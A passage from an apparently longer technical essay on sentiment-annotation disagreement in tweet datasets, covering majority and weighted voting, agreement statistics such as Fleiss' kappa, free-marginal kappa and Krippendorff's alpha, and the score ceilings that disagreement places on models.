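Defaulting to neutral nearly doubles the chance of a neutral label. If an arbitrator settles every disagreement, the outcome is close to the original 50/30/20, so the builders have paid four people for roughly what one random annotator would have given them. A real arbitrator who studies the guidelines and the earlier votes would be more predictable, but mainly because the builders chose whose reading to follow.

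### A class for complicated tweets

Some dataset builders, including Abdulmumin and colleagues, offer annotators a label for tweets that fit nowhere else. STS-Gold had "mixed" and "other". These labels resolve few disagreements if annotators rarely agree on when to use them. All three STS-Gold annotators chose "other" for only four tweets, while they disagreed on 794. Builders may also drop the tweets that get such a label. *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022), a study of political tweets, left out every tweet its annotators marked "indeterminate".

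Kenyon-Dean and colleagues proposed keeping tweets without a majority in a "complicated" class that models would have to recognise. They built the McGill dataset partly to test this idea, and its votes also show how much discarding those tweets matters.

The 7,026 tweets were mostly about sport, food, media and consumer technology, with a small general group. Contributors on CrowdFlower, an online labour marketplace, had to get eight of ten test questions right to start. One in ten of the tweets they then labelled was a hidden test, and the researchers threw out the work of anyone who scored below 80% on these. Each contributor could label at most 400 tweets, and the dataset includes votes from 181 people.

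| Votes for the leading label | Tweets | Share | Share of these with "objective" in the lead | Classifier's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2,415 | 34.4% | 78% | 0.80 |
| Four | 2,090 | 29.7% | 63% | 0.68 |
| Three | 1,968 | 28.0% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Two | 553 | 7.9% | – | – |

The classifier was simple even for 2018, a logistic regression using word counts, word vectors and a dictionary of emotional words. The researchers trained it on every tweet with a majority for positive, negative or objective, and scored it on held-out tweets. Its macro-F1 was 0.67 overall, 0.80 on unanimous tweets and 0.53 on tweets with three matching votes. Testing the same classifier only on unanimous tweets would have raised its reported score by 13 points.

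Accuracy would also have risen because always answering "objective" is right on about 78% of the unanimous tweets but only 50% of those with three matching votes. A constant answer scores low on macro-F1, so the rise from 0.53 to 0.80 doesn't come just from the change in class mix.

The classifier's falling scores don't establish the conclusion Kenyon-Dean and colleagues draw from them, that disagreement can't simply be human error because tweets that split people are different in kind. If tired or careless annotators had caused the splits, more of the three-vote gold labels would be wrong, and even a good classifier would score lower on those tweets. The screening is better evidence, since people who had passed the tests still gave only a third of the tweets five matching votes. But the test questions covered only tweets the researchers considered clear, so they can't show how careful people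 were with the rest.

The classifier did poorly on the "complicated" class, which combined the 553 tweets without a majority and 62 that had a majority for "complicated". It found only 14% of these tweets, mostly labeling the rest "objective", and only 20% of the tweets it called complicated belonged in the class. Its F1 was 0.16 on "complicated", compared with 0.79 on objective tweets, 0.60 on positive ones and 0.50 on negative ones.

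A better model would probably score higher, but there's a limit to how well any model could do. Five votes on the exam tweet fail to produce a majority in only 28% of draws, so the tweet would usually land in an ordinary class and sometimes in the complicated one. Whether a divided tweet ends up in the complicated class depends partly on chance, which a model can't predict from the text.

### Should a benchmark drop its split tweets?

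Benchmarks that drop tweets without a majority usually do so because the labels can't be trusted. The SemEval organisers described sentences without a majority as "likely to be controversial cases", and it's hard to see what a model learns, or a researcher learns about it, from a gold label that two of five people chose. If a tie rule picked the label, a model gets credit for matching the rule. This adds noise to every score, which makes it harder to tell a better model from a worse one. A researcher who only wants to rank two systems might reasonably prefer a smaller set of tweets that most readers agree about. AfriSenti, a benchmark of tweets in African languages, also discards full splits.

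A company that runs a sentiment program on incoming tweets can't drop the ones annotators would disagree on, because nobody has voted on them. This is Kenyon-Dean and colleagues' main objection to removing such tweets from benchmarks. Annotators split on about a quarter of the tweets collected for STS-Gold, and a program that scores well on the other three quarters will have to classify tweets like the missing ones as soon as somebody uses it. Its success rate will then be lower than its benchmark score, if success on such tweets can be measured at all.

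In the McGill data, tweets that annotators disagreed on were more often positive or negative, so a strict filter also removes a disproportionate share of the tweets that express feelings. Most users of a sentiment program care about those tweets.

Discarding tweets that have no majority label doesn't remove all the divided ones. With three votes and a majority rule, the exam tweet stays in the benchmark 82% of the time, and in 39% of those cases its gold label is neutral or negative. The builders couldn't distinguish a two-to-one vote on the exam tweet from a two-to-one vote on a clear tweet that one person misread. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues recommend at least five votes per tweet because three can't separate the levels of agreement. Five votes separate them better, though many tweets as divided as the exam tweet would still be among the three-to-two cases.

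The experiments also don't support dropping split tweets from the training data. The classifier scored 0.80 on unanimous tweets when trained on tweets with all levels of agreement, and 0.79 when trained only on unanimous ones. The second training set was much smaller, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the split tweets didn't do much harm.

### Weighted voting

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene's procedure gives them different weights. On tweets, its steps are:

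1. Make a provisional guess at each tweet's true label from the votes. If three of five people chose "neutral", call the tweet 60% neutral.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each label is, and to estimate a table of error rates for each annotator. The table holds the probability that annotator *i* answers *l* when the true label is *k*.
3. Use the tables to guess the true labels again. Votes from people with low error rates now count for more.
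4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a tweet's true label is *k* is proportional to

$$p_k \prod_i \theta^{(i)}_{k,\,v_i},$$

where *p* is how common the label is, *v* is the vote of annotator *i*, and θ is the entry for that vote in the annotator's table.

Suppose one annotator, who gives the true label 90% of the time, calls a tweet positive, and two others, who are right 60% of the time, call it neutral. If the three labels are equally common and errors fall evenly on the two wrong labels, positive gets 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, neutral gets 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, and negative gets 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002. Positive therefore has a probability of 64% and is the most likely label, even though two of the three annotators chose neutral.

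MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, uses the same loop with a simpler model of the annotator. On each item, the annotator either gives the true label or "spams", which means ignoring the text and choosing by personal habit, such as always clicking the first option. The program estimates how often each person spams and which labels they choose when they do. With three labels, it needs three numbers per person instead of the six that Dawid and Skene's tables need, so it can work better for people who labelled only a few tweets. It also gives each tweet a confidence score, so builders can discard the least certain tweets.

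Weighting votes can work well when there is a right answer to check against. In *Cheap and Fast*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) improved non-expert workers' labels on two language tasks by correcting for each worker's biases. Weighting is also a sensible defence against people who click at random.

Both procedures assume that every tweet has one true label, that annotators' errors are independent given that label, and that each annotator's error rates stay constant. The last assumption failed for the Setswana annotators, whose agreement fell from batch to batch. Wu, Wong and colleagues (2021) found that online workers' answers to subjective questions got worse the longer they worked, but the decline was smaller when workers received timely scores for answer quality.

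For sentiment, the bigger problem is assuming that each tweet has one true label. Suppose five careful annotators label the same 100 tweets, of which 40 are plainly positive, 20 are plainly negative and 40 are factual reports of bad news. They agree on the plainly positive and negative tweets, but three of them consistently call bad news neutral and the other two consistently call it negative.

Step 1 gives each report a 60% probability of being neutral and a 40% probability of being negative. Step 2 estimates that the two dissenters say "negative" whether the truth is negative or neutral, so their votes on the reports don't help distinguish the two. The probability of "neutral" rises from 60% to 88% after one round, to 99.5% after two, and to practically 100% after that. The procedure has turned a three-to-two difference of opinion into near certainty, and it treats the two dissenters as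 having made the same mistake forty times. MACE would treat them in much the same way, as people with a habit of clicking "negative".

Here the weights measure how closely each annotator agrees with the others, but they are treated as a measure of reliability. An ordinary dataset has no independent way to check whether the two match. This matters most when the disagreement is systematic, because random mistakes mostly cancel out while consistent differences in how people interpret tweets add up.

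### Whose votes does the majority drop?

If disagreement were random, every annotator would lose about as many votes as any other. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) tested this in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. One of their three datasets held 14,071 texts that 1,481 people had labelled for sentiment, with about four votes per text. The researchers reduced a five-point scale to positive and negative, and counted a label as the majority if at least half of a text's annotators chose it. They then compared each annotator's votes with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels and corrects for chance.

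Around a third of the annotators, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with the majority label. This agreement varied a lot by task. In a dataset on emotions, the majority vote on joy represented the annotators fairly evenly, while the majority vote on disgust had a kappa below 0.3 with 27 of the 82 annotators.

Inattentive annotators would also agree poorly with the majority, so the researchers compared demographic groups, reasoning that carelessness shouldn't differ between them. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators had 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The averages for moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) did not differ significantly, nor did those for men and women.

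The racial gap is small next to the differences among individuals. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, five times the gap, so race tells you little about whether the majority will outvote a given person. The test's degrees of freedom imply 2,390 annotators, but the dataset has only 1,481, so either some people were counted more than once or a number is wrong. If people were counted more than once, the evidence for the gap is weaker than the p-value suggests. The figure of 450 doesn't depend on this test, but the individual scores are rough because each person labelled only about 40 texts on average.

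Majority voting would produce some gap of this kind even if nobody intended it. A small group of annotators who read some texts differently from the rest of the pool will seldom be in the majority on those texts. Collecting more votes from the same pool makes this more certain, because a larger panel is more likely to match the pool's majority. Dataset builders can change the outcome by recruiting a different pool or, as Prabhakaran and colleagues urge, by keeping the individual votes. Weighted voting would probably widen the gap, since it gives less weight to the annotators who agree least with the rest.

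## How is agreement measured, and why do two statistics disagree about the same votes?

Dataset papers usually report annotator agreement alongside the gold labels, and researchers can choose among several formulas to measure it. On the same votes, one popular formula can give 0.19 and another 0.78 because they are based on different assumptions about how people guess.

### Counting matching pairs

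The most direct measure is pairwise agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen annotators give the same item the same label, averaged over items. Suppose annotators A, B and C vote on six tweets.

| Tweet | A | B | C | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | neutral | neutral | neutral | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | neutral | neutral | negative | 1 of 3 |
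| 4 | positive | neutral | positive | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | negative | negative | negative | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | positive | neutral | negative | 0 of 3 |

In total, 11 of the 18 pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.61. If *m* people vote on a tweet and *n* of them choose label *k*, the tweet's agreement is

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k - 1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

Five votes make ten pairs, and four of those pairs match in a three-to-two vote, so its pairwise agreement is 0.4. The published McGill counts show how many votes each tweet's leading label got, which puts the dataset's pairwise agreement between 0.62 and 0.65.

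Observed agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between datasets. Artstein and Poesio give two reasons in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. First, people match more often by chance when there are fewer labels. Two people choosing evenly at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Second, chance agreement rises when some labels are much more common than others. If 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another, two people who guess in those proportions agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than guessing.

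### Three models of a guesser

The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that guessing would produce and rescale what is left:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The numerator is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Chance agreement can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from a model of guessing. The three best-known statistics all assume that annotators guess independently, but they differ in how often a guesser would pick each label.

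Cohen's kappa, from 1960, compares two annotators and assumes that each guesses according to personal habit. The habits come from the data. If B used label *k* for a share *p* of the tweets and C used it for a share *q*, then

$$\text{chance} = \sum_k p_k\, q_k.$$

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, works for any number of annotators and assumes that they all guess from one common distribution, the share *p* of all votes that went to each label:

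$$\text{chance} = \sum_k p_k^2.$$

Free-marginal kappa assumes that a guesser picks each of the *K* labels equally often, so chance agreement is *K* × (1/*K*)² = 1/*K*. The "marginals" are the totals in the margins of a table of votes, which show how often annotators used each label.

Annotators B and C in the table above agree on three of the six tweets. B voted positive once, neutral four times and negative once, while C voted positive twice, neutral once and negative three times.

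| Statistic | Chance agreement for B and C | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | (1×2 + 4×1 + 1×3) / 36 = 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Fleiss' kappa | (3² + 5² + 4²) / 144 = 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.25 |

Cohen's kappa is the highest because B favours neutral and C favours negative. Two people with such different habits would rarely match by guessing, so their three matches count for more. Artstein and Poesio compare this to consulting two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. The analysts agree less often than two like-minded ones would, but a recommendation they both make is more trustworthy. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling everyone's label use, as Fleiss did, when the aim is to judge whether different people would reproduce the labels.

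Cohen's kappa often can't be used on crowdsourced datasets. Warrens (2010), in *Inequalities between multi-rater kappas*, notes that a table of how many annotators chose each label for each item is enough to compute Fleiss' kappa and free-marginal kappa. The versions of Cohen's kappa for several annotators also require knowing who cast which vote. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends not Cohen's kappa but Scott's pi, a 1955 statistic that pools the label use of two annotators.

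For all six tweets and all three annotators, Fleiss' kappa is 0.41 and free-marginal kappa is 0.42. The two are close because the annotators used the labels almost equally often, with 6 positive, 7 neutral and 5 negative votes.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the size of a disagreement

These three statistics count every mismatch the same. On tweet 6, A voted positive, B neutral and C negative, and the clash between A and C weighs no more than the clash between A and B. Krippendorff's alpha allows for degrees of disagreement. It has the form

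$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines the observed disagreement *Dₒ* as the average disagreement between votes on the same item, and *Dₑ* as the disagreement to expect if the votes had nothing to do with the items. The researcher decides how much weight to give each kind of mismatch. A common choice for sentiment is to code negative, neutral and positive as −1, 0 and 1 and square the difference, so a mismatch between neutral and positive counts as 1 and a mismatch between negative and positive counts as 4.

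In the six tweets, six mismatched pairs count as 1 each and one counts as 4, so *Dₒ* is 10/18 = 0.56. Comparing every vote with every other vote in the table gives a *Dₑ* of 1.29, so alpha is 0.57. If B had voted negative on tweet 4 instead of neutral, there would still be 11 matching pairs and free-marginal kappa would still be 0.42, but alpha would drop to 0.37.

If every mismatch has a weight of 1, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa. For the original table, alpha is 0.44 and kappa is 0.41. The difference comes from alpha's correction for small samples, which shrinks as the data grow. Alpha can also handle missing votes, which is useful when some tweets have three votes and others five.

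The result depends on how heavily each kind of mismatch counts. Krippendorff's worked example, with four observers and 12 items, gives 0.74 if all mismatches count equally and 0.85 if they are weighted by squared distance. Artstein and Poesio think weighted coefficients suit many language tasks better, but warn that the choice of distances makes the values harder to interpret. Squared distances also place neutral halfway between positive and negative. That seems reasonable for a tweet with weak feeling, but less so for one that mixes strong praise with an insult, which annotators may also call neutral.

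### The same 200 tweets score 0.19 and 0.78

Fleiss' kappa and free-marginal kappa can be far apart when one label dominates. Suppose three annotators label 200 tweets, most of them plain news.

| Votes | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Three neutral | 150 |
| Two neutral, one positive | 24 |
| Two neutral, one negative | 21 |
| Three positive | 2 |
| Three negative | 3 |

The annotators are unanimous on 155 tweets and split two to one on 45, so pairwise agreement is (155 + 45/3) / 200 = 0.85. Of the 600 votes, 90% are neutral, 5% positive and 5% negative. For Fleiss' kappa, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, and

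$$\kappa_{\text{Fleiss}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.815}{1 - 0.815} = 0.19, \qquad \kappa_{\text{free}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.78.$$

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. It arises because Fleiss' formula assumes that annotators who guessed would also choose "neutral" 90% of the time. Two people who guessed this way and divided their other labels evenly would agree on 81.5% of the tweets, only slightly less than the annotators' 85%.

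Fleiss' kappa can never be higher than free-marginal kappa on the same votes, as Warrens proved for any number of annotators. Squares can't be negative, so

$$0 \le \sum_k \left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2 = \sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac{2}{K} + \tfrac{1}{K} = \sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

Fleiss' chance term is therefore at least 1/*K*, and equals it only when annotators use all the labels equally often. Kappa can also be written as 1 − (1 − observed)/(1 − chance), which gets smaller as chance gets larger, so Fleiss' kappa is never higher than free-marginal kappa. Cohen's kappa can be higher or lower than free-marginal kappa. It was higher for B and C, but it is usually lower when both annotators favour the same label.

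### Is the low value a mistake?

Artstein and Poesio defend the chance-corrected statistic. When one category is very common, annotators can reach high agreement by applying it indiscriminately, so they argue that the real test is agreement on the rare categories. In the example, annotators cast 60 positive or negative votes, and 15 of them were on tweets where the other two annotators chose the same label. If one annotator labels a tweet positive or negative, there is a 25% chance that another will give it the same label. A company searching for unhappy customers would learn more from that 25% than from the 85% overall agreement.

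Their algebra makes the connection explicit for two annotators and two categories. Let δ be the share of items that both put in the rare category and ε half the share on which they differ. When both are small, kappa is approximately

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon},$$

which is the probability that an item one person called rare also got that label from the other.

But sometimes annotators agree on "neutral" because the tweets are neutral. Suppose that all three choose neutral for 198 of 200 tweets, and that one person votes positive on each of the other two. Pairwise agreement is 0.993 and free-marginal kappa is 0.99, but Fleiss' kappa is just below zero, which is usually read as agreement no better than chance. The annotators may have read every tweet carefully or clicked neutral without reading, and no statistic computed from these votes could distinguish the two cases. Researchers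 would need hidden test questions or a batch with more positive and negative tweets. If every vote is neutral, Fleiss' kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, invent an example in which three teams estimate pilots' years of experience. One team met mostly beginners and disagreed about only one pilot out of seven, but its Fleiss' kappa is about −0.05 because 20 of its 21 ratings were the same number. The team that scored highest met a wide mix of pilots and disagreed about all seven.

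Quarfoot and Levine found similar gaps between agreement indices in real data. Eight experts rated 12 geometry problems on 14 scales, including how likely a problem was to give students a positive view of mathematics. On that scale, Fleiss' kappa and two closely related indices were between 0.17 and 0.20, while two indices less affected by lopsided ratings were 0.61 and 0.71. With so few problems and raters, standard errors were often around 0.2, but sampling error can't explain the gap because all five indices used the same ratings. Quarfoot and Levine prefer the less affected indices because they think a good index should give roughly the same result for a given level of agreement, whatever mix of items the raters saw.

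I think the two statistics measure different things here. The raw agreement of 0.85 estimates how often a second reader would repeat a tweet's label, and free-marginal kappa only rescales it. Fleiss' kappa comes closer to measuring whether the annotators could reliably pick out the few emotional tweets, though the agreement on each label separately is a better measure of that.

### From S to free-marginal kappa

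The assumption of equally likely labels is older than either Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein used it in 1954 in a statistic for two raters, which they called S. Other researchers reinvented the formula several times. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (Warrens, 2012) lists Janson and Vegelius's C and Janes's RE, both from 1979, and a kappa that Brennan and Prediger proposed in 1981. Justus Randolph extended S to more than two raters in 2005 and named the result free-marginal kappa.

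Randolph offered free-marginal kappa as an alternative to Fleiss' kappa, using a distinction that Brennan and Prediger had drawn. Sometimes raters know beforehand how many items belong in each category, as when a teacher must award exactly ten top grades. The marginals are then fixed, and even a rater who guesses must meet the quotas, so it makes sense to compute chance agreement from them. Tweet annotators usually have no quotas and are free to call every tweet neutral. On this argument, how often they used each label is a result of their judgements, so it shouldn't be used to calculate chance agreement. *AfriSenti (2023)* used free-marginal kappa for a related reason, that Fleiss' kappa can be low despite high agreement when labels are unbalanced.

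The argument does not show that guesses would be uniform. An annotator who is free to choose any label, and has just read fifty neutral tweets, will probably guess "neutral". Scott objected to S in 1955 and proposed estimating the guessing distribution from the labels people used, an idea Fleiss later extended.

Brennan and Prediger's reply, as Warrens (2010) reports it, is that only one of the two annotators has to guess evenly. If one picks each label with probability 1/*K* and the other picks label *k* with any probability *q*, they match with probability

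$$\sum_k \frac{1}{K}\, q_k = \frac{1}{K},$$

because the *q* values add up to 1. This makes the assumption less demanding, but it still fails when both people have the same habit. Two bored annotators who always click "neutral" get a free-marginal kappa of 1.

### An extra label nobody uses

Scott's other objection was that S depends on the number of labels on offer. With observed agreement *P*, free-marginal kappa is

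$$\frac{K P - 1}{K - 1}.$$

If two annotators match on two thirds of the tweets, a statistic that treats all labels as equally likely by chance gives 0.33 with two labels, 0.50 with three and 0.58 with five. Researchers could therefore raise their score by adding a label that no annotator uses. Fleiss' kappa wouldn't change, since a label with no votes adds nothing to its estimate of chance agreement.

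Counting the McGill dataset's seldom-used "complicated" label raises free-marginal kappa. Kappa is between 0.49 and 0.53 with all four labels, and between 0.43 and 0.47 if the same votes are scored as though there had been only three. The number of labels also affects what the overall kappa of 0.76 for the Setswana tweets means. It corresponds to a pairwise agreement of 0.81 if Abdulmumin and colleagues counted all five labels they offered, and 0.84 if they counted only positive, neutral and negative.

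Warrens (2012) notes that the statistician De Mast considers this criticism of S misguided. A reasonable defence of S is that annotators are less likely to match by luck with five labels than with two, so the same agreement is better evidence that they were responding to the text. But this holds only if a guesser might choose any of the five, and annotators who ignore "complicated" when they are paying attention probably also ignore it when they are guessing.

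Merging labels also changes the score. Warrens proved that when two raters don't agree perfectly, some way of merging categories always raises S. The same algebra applies to free-marginal kappa. With three labels, merging two raises it if more than a quarter of all mismatches are between those two. In the table of six tweets, merging neutral with negative raises the value from 0.42 to 0.56, while merging positive with negative lowers it to 0.33. The SemEval organisers merged the easily confused labels "objective" and "neutral", a kind of change that tends to raise agreement scores. That doesn't make the merger wrong, but scores from before and after it can't be compared.

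### What counts as good agreement?

Papers often use a scale to translate a kappa value into a verbal rating. Landis and Koch published the best-known scale in 1977, for medical data. In 1980, Krippendorff set stricter limits for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and many researchers in computational linguistics adopted them.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
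| 0.19 | slight | too low to draw conclusions |
| 0.45 | moderate | too low to draw conclusions |
| 0.65 | substantial | too low to draw conclusions |
| 0.78 | substantial | tentative conclusions only |
| 0.85 | almost perfect | good |

A value that counts as "substantial" on one scale can therefore be "unusable" on the other. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". *AfriSenti* uses another scale, describing free-marginal kappas from 0.40 to 0.75 as "intermediate to good", and *AfriHate (2025)*, a collection of hateful and abusive tweets in African languages, describes a range of 0.46 to 0.81 as "medium to high". No experiment has shown that labels become good enough for a benchmark at any of these cut-offs.

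A cut-off for one statistic also can't be applied to another. Krippendorff set his limits for alpha, which is close to Fleiss' kappa when all mismatches count equally. With three labels, annotators reach a free-marginal kappa of 0.80 when 87% of pairs match, but they need 96% to reach a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 if their label use is split 90/5/5. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* advises caution with general cut-offs even for a single statistic, because the values depend strongly on how common each category is.

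The choice of tweets also affects agreement, so a high kappa can reflect tweets that are easy to label as well as careful annotators. In *AfriHate*, agreement was highest for Kinyarwanda and Twi, and the researchers suggest this may be because they hand-picked tweets that were likely to be abusive.

### Reporting agreement so that others can use it

A dataset paper that reports only "κ = 0.78" doesn't give readers enough information to interpret the number. It should name the statistic and report the observed pairwise agreement, the number of labels annotators could choose from, the share of votes each label received, and a confidence interval. Readers can then use the agreement, number of labels and label shares to calculate both Fleiss' kappa and free-marginal kappa, or undo the chance correction to estimate a ceiling on model scores. Releasing the individual votes is better still, because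 calculating alpha and the agreement on each label requires more detail.

Researchers can get a confidence interval for kappa by bootstrapping. They draw tweets at random from the dataset, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, compute kappa on that sample, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Gwet (2008) explains in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that the variance formula Fleiss published in 1971 is valid only if the true kappa is zero. Researchers can use it to test whether annotators did better than chance, which they nearly always do, but not to find out how precise the estimate is.

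Gwet gives a formula that works for other values. For the 200 news tweets, it puts Fleiss' kappa between about 0.01 and 0.37, while the interval for free-marginal kappa is about 0.72 to 0.83. Fleiss' kappa is much less certain because it depends heavily on the five tweets that all three annotators called positive or all three called negative. A few more or fewer such tweets would change it a lot. Because there are only five, the interval for Fleiss' kappa is itself rough.

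Both intervals allow for a different sample of tweets but not for different annotators. The choice of annotators can change kappa considerably, which Gwet shows with a study in which nine psychologists sorted 40 images into five stages of physical development. Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for all nine, 0.69 without one of them, and 0.60 without a different one. With two left out, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 depending on who remained. Many tweet datasets have only three annotators, so a single unusual annotator has more influence than in a group of nine.

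## What is the highest score a model can get against such labels?

The highest score a model can get depends on how the benchmark scores its answers. If the benchmark compares each answer with one random annotator's vote, the maximum can be calculated from the share of annotators who chose each label for each tweet. A published kappa, which measures how much annotators agree, narrows the maximum to a range. Some other scoring methods allow much higher scores.

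### The largest label share

On the exam tweet, with its 50/30/20 split between positive, neutral and negative, always answering "positive" matches one random annotator half the time. Varying the answer doesn't help. A model that answers "positive" 80% of the time and "neutral" otherwise is right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, because every "neutral" gives up a 0.50 chance for a 0.30 chance. The best strategy is always to give the most common label, so the ceiling on one tweet is its largest label share. The ceiling on a benchmark is the average of these,

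$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_k s_k(x)\right],$$

where *sₖ(x)* is the share of annotators who would give tweet *x* the label *k*.

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, state the same result as an error floor, which is the average of 1 minus the largest share. With two labels, the floor is the average of the smaller share. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, point out that this calculation doesn't require a model or the items themselves. A hospital could estimate the error floor for a diagnosis from its doctors' stated confidence without storing any patient data.

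Pairwise agreement comes from the same shares. Two random annotators both choose label *k* with probability *sₖ²*, so

$$A = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k s_k(x)^2\right].$$

For the exam tweet, this is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so two annotators match 38% of the time, while a model that always answers "positive" matches an annotator 50% of the time. The model can score higher without understanding the tweet better than people do, because it always gives the most common reading, while a random annotator sometimes reads exhaustion in the tweet.

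The ceiling is never lower than pairwise agreement. If *m* is the largest share on a tweet, then

$$\sum_k s_k^2 \;\le\; \sum_k m\, s_k \;=\; m,$$

because no share is larger than *m* and the shares add up to 1. This holds on every tweet, so it also holds for the averages. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Against one random annotator, pairwise agreement is a lower bound on the ceiling.

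| Label shares | Pairwise agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Even three-way split | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two numbers are equal only if every label that anyone chooses for a tweet is equally popular, in which case no answer has a higher expected score than copying a random annotator.

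### From kappa to a range

Dataset papers rarely publish label shares, but many publish a kappa. If a dataset has *K* labels and a free-marginal kappa of κ, the ceiling against one random annotator satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\kappa \;\;\le\;\; C \;\;\le\;\; \frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\sqrt{\kappa}.$$

The lower end is pairwise agreement, *A*. Free-marginal kappa is (*A* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*), and solving for *A* gives the expression on the left. Deriving the upper end takes three steps.

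1. Write a tweet's largest share as *m* = 1/*K* + *d*. The other labels share the remaining 1 − *m*, and their squares add up to the least when they divide it evenly. The agreement *a* on this tweet is therefore at least

$$m^2 + \frac{(1-m)^2}{K-1} = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{d^2}{1 - 1/K}.$$

2. Rescale the tweet's agreement in the same way as kappa, so that κₓ = (*a* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*). The inequality in step 1 then becomes *d* ≤ (1 − 1/*K*)√κₓ, which gives *m* ≤ 1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*)√κₓ.

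3. Average over the tweets. The average of κₓ is the dataset's kappa, and an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. Replacing the average of √κₓ with √κ gives the upper end.

For three labels, the range looks like this:

| Free-marginal kappa | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
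| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The ceiling is at the lower end when, on each tweet, annotators either all agree or split evenly among some of the labels. It is at the upper end when every tweet is equally hard, with one label leading by the same margin and the others tied for second, though the leading label can differ from tweet to tweet.

Two invented datasets show how different these cases are. In the first, all annotators agree on 40% of the tweets and divide evenly among the three labels on the other 60%. In the second, every tweet has one label chosen by 75.5% of the annotators and two chosen by 12.25% each. Both have a pairwise agreement of 0.60 and a kappa of 0.4, but the ceiling is 0.60 in the first and 0.755 in the second. A model that scores 0.60 has therefore reached the ceiling on the first dataset but could still gain 0.155 on the second. With only two votes per tweet, the datasets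 would be indistinguishable no matter how many tweets were labeled. Even three votes per tweet would distinguish them only slightly, since all three would match on about 47% of tweets in the first and 43% in the second.

The range of possible ceilings is widest at a kappa of 0.25, where it spans a sixth of the scale for three labels. The McGill dataset has four labels and a pairwise agreement between 0.62 and 0.65, so its ceiling against one random annotator is between 0.62 and 0.80.

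### Where the square root comes from

The upper end comes from an old result about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new item by copying the label of the most similar item they have seen. With unlimited data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so the classifier is in effect copying another annotator's vote. Its error rate then approaches the probability that two independent votes on the same item differ. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) writes this probability as the sum, over all labels, of each label's share of the votes times 1 minus that share.

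Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out in 1967 how this error rate limits the best possible one. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), on hiding which websites people visit from someone who watches their encrypted traffic, gives their bound in the form

$$R^* \ge \frac{K-1}{K}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{K}{K-1}R}\right),$$

where *R* is the nearest-neighbour error and *R\** is the error floor. If *R* is the disagreement between two annotators, the expression under the square root is exactly free-marginal kappa, and 1 minus the bound is the upper end of the range.

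The bound can also be written as *R* / (1 + √κ). Since √κ is at most 1, the error floor is always at least half the disagreement rate. If two annotators disagree on 20% of tweets, no model can match a random annotator on more than 90% of them, however many labels there are. The ceiling is also provably at least the agreement rate, here 80%, so the error floor is at most 20%.

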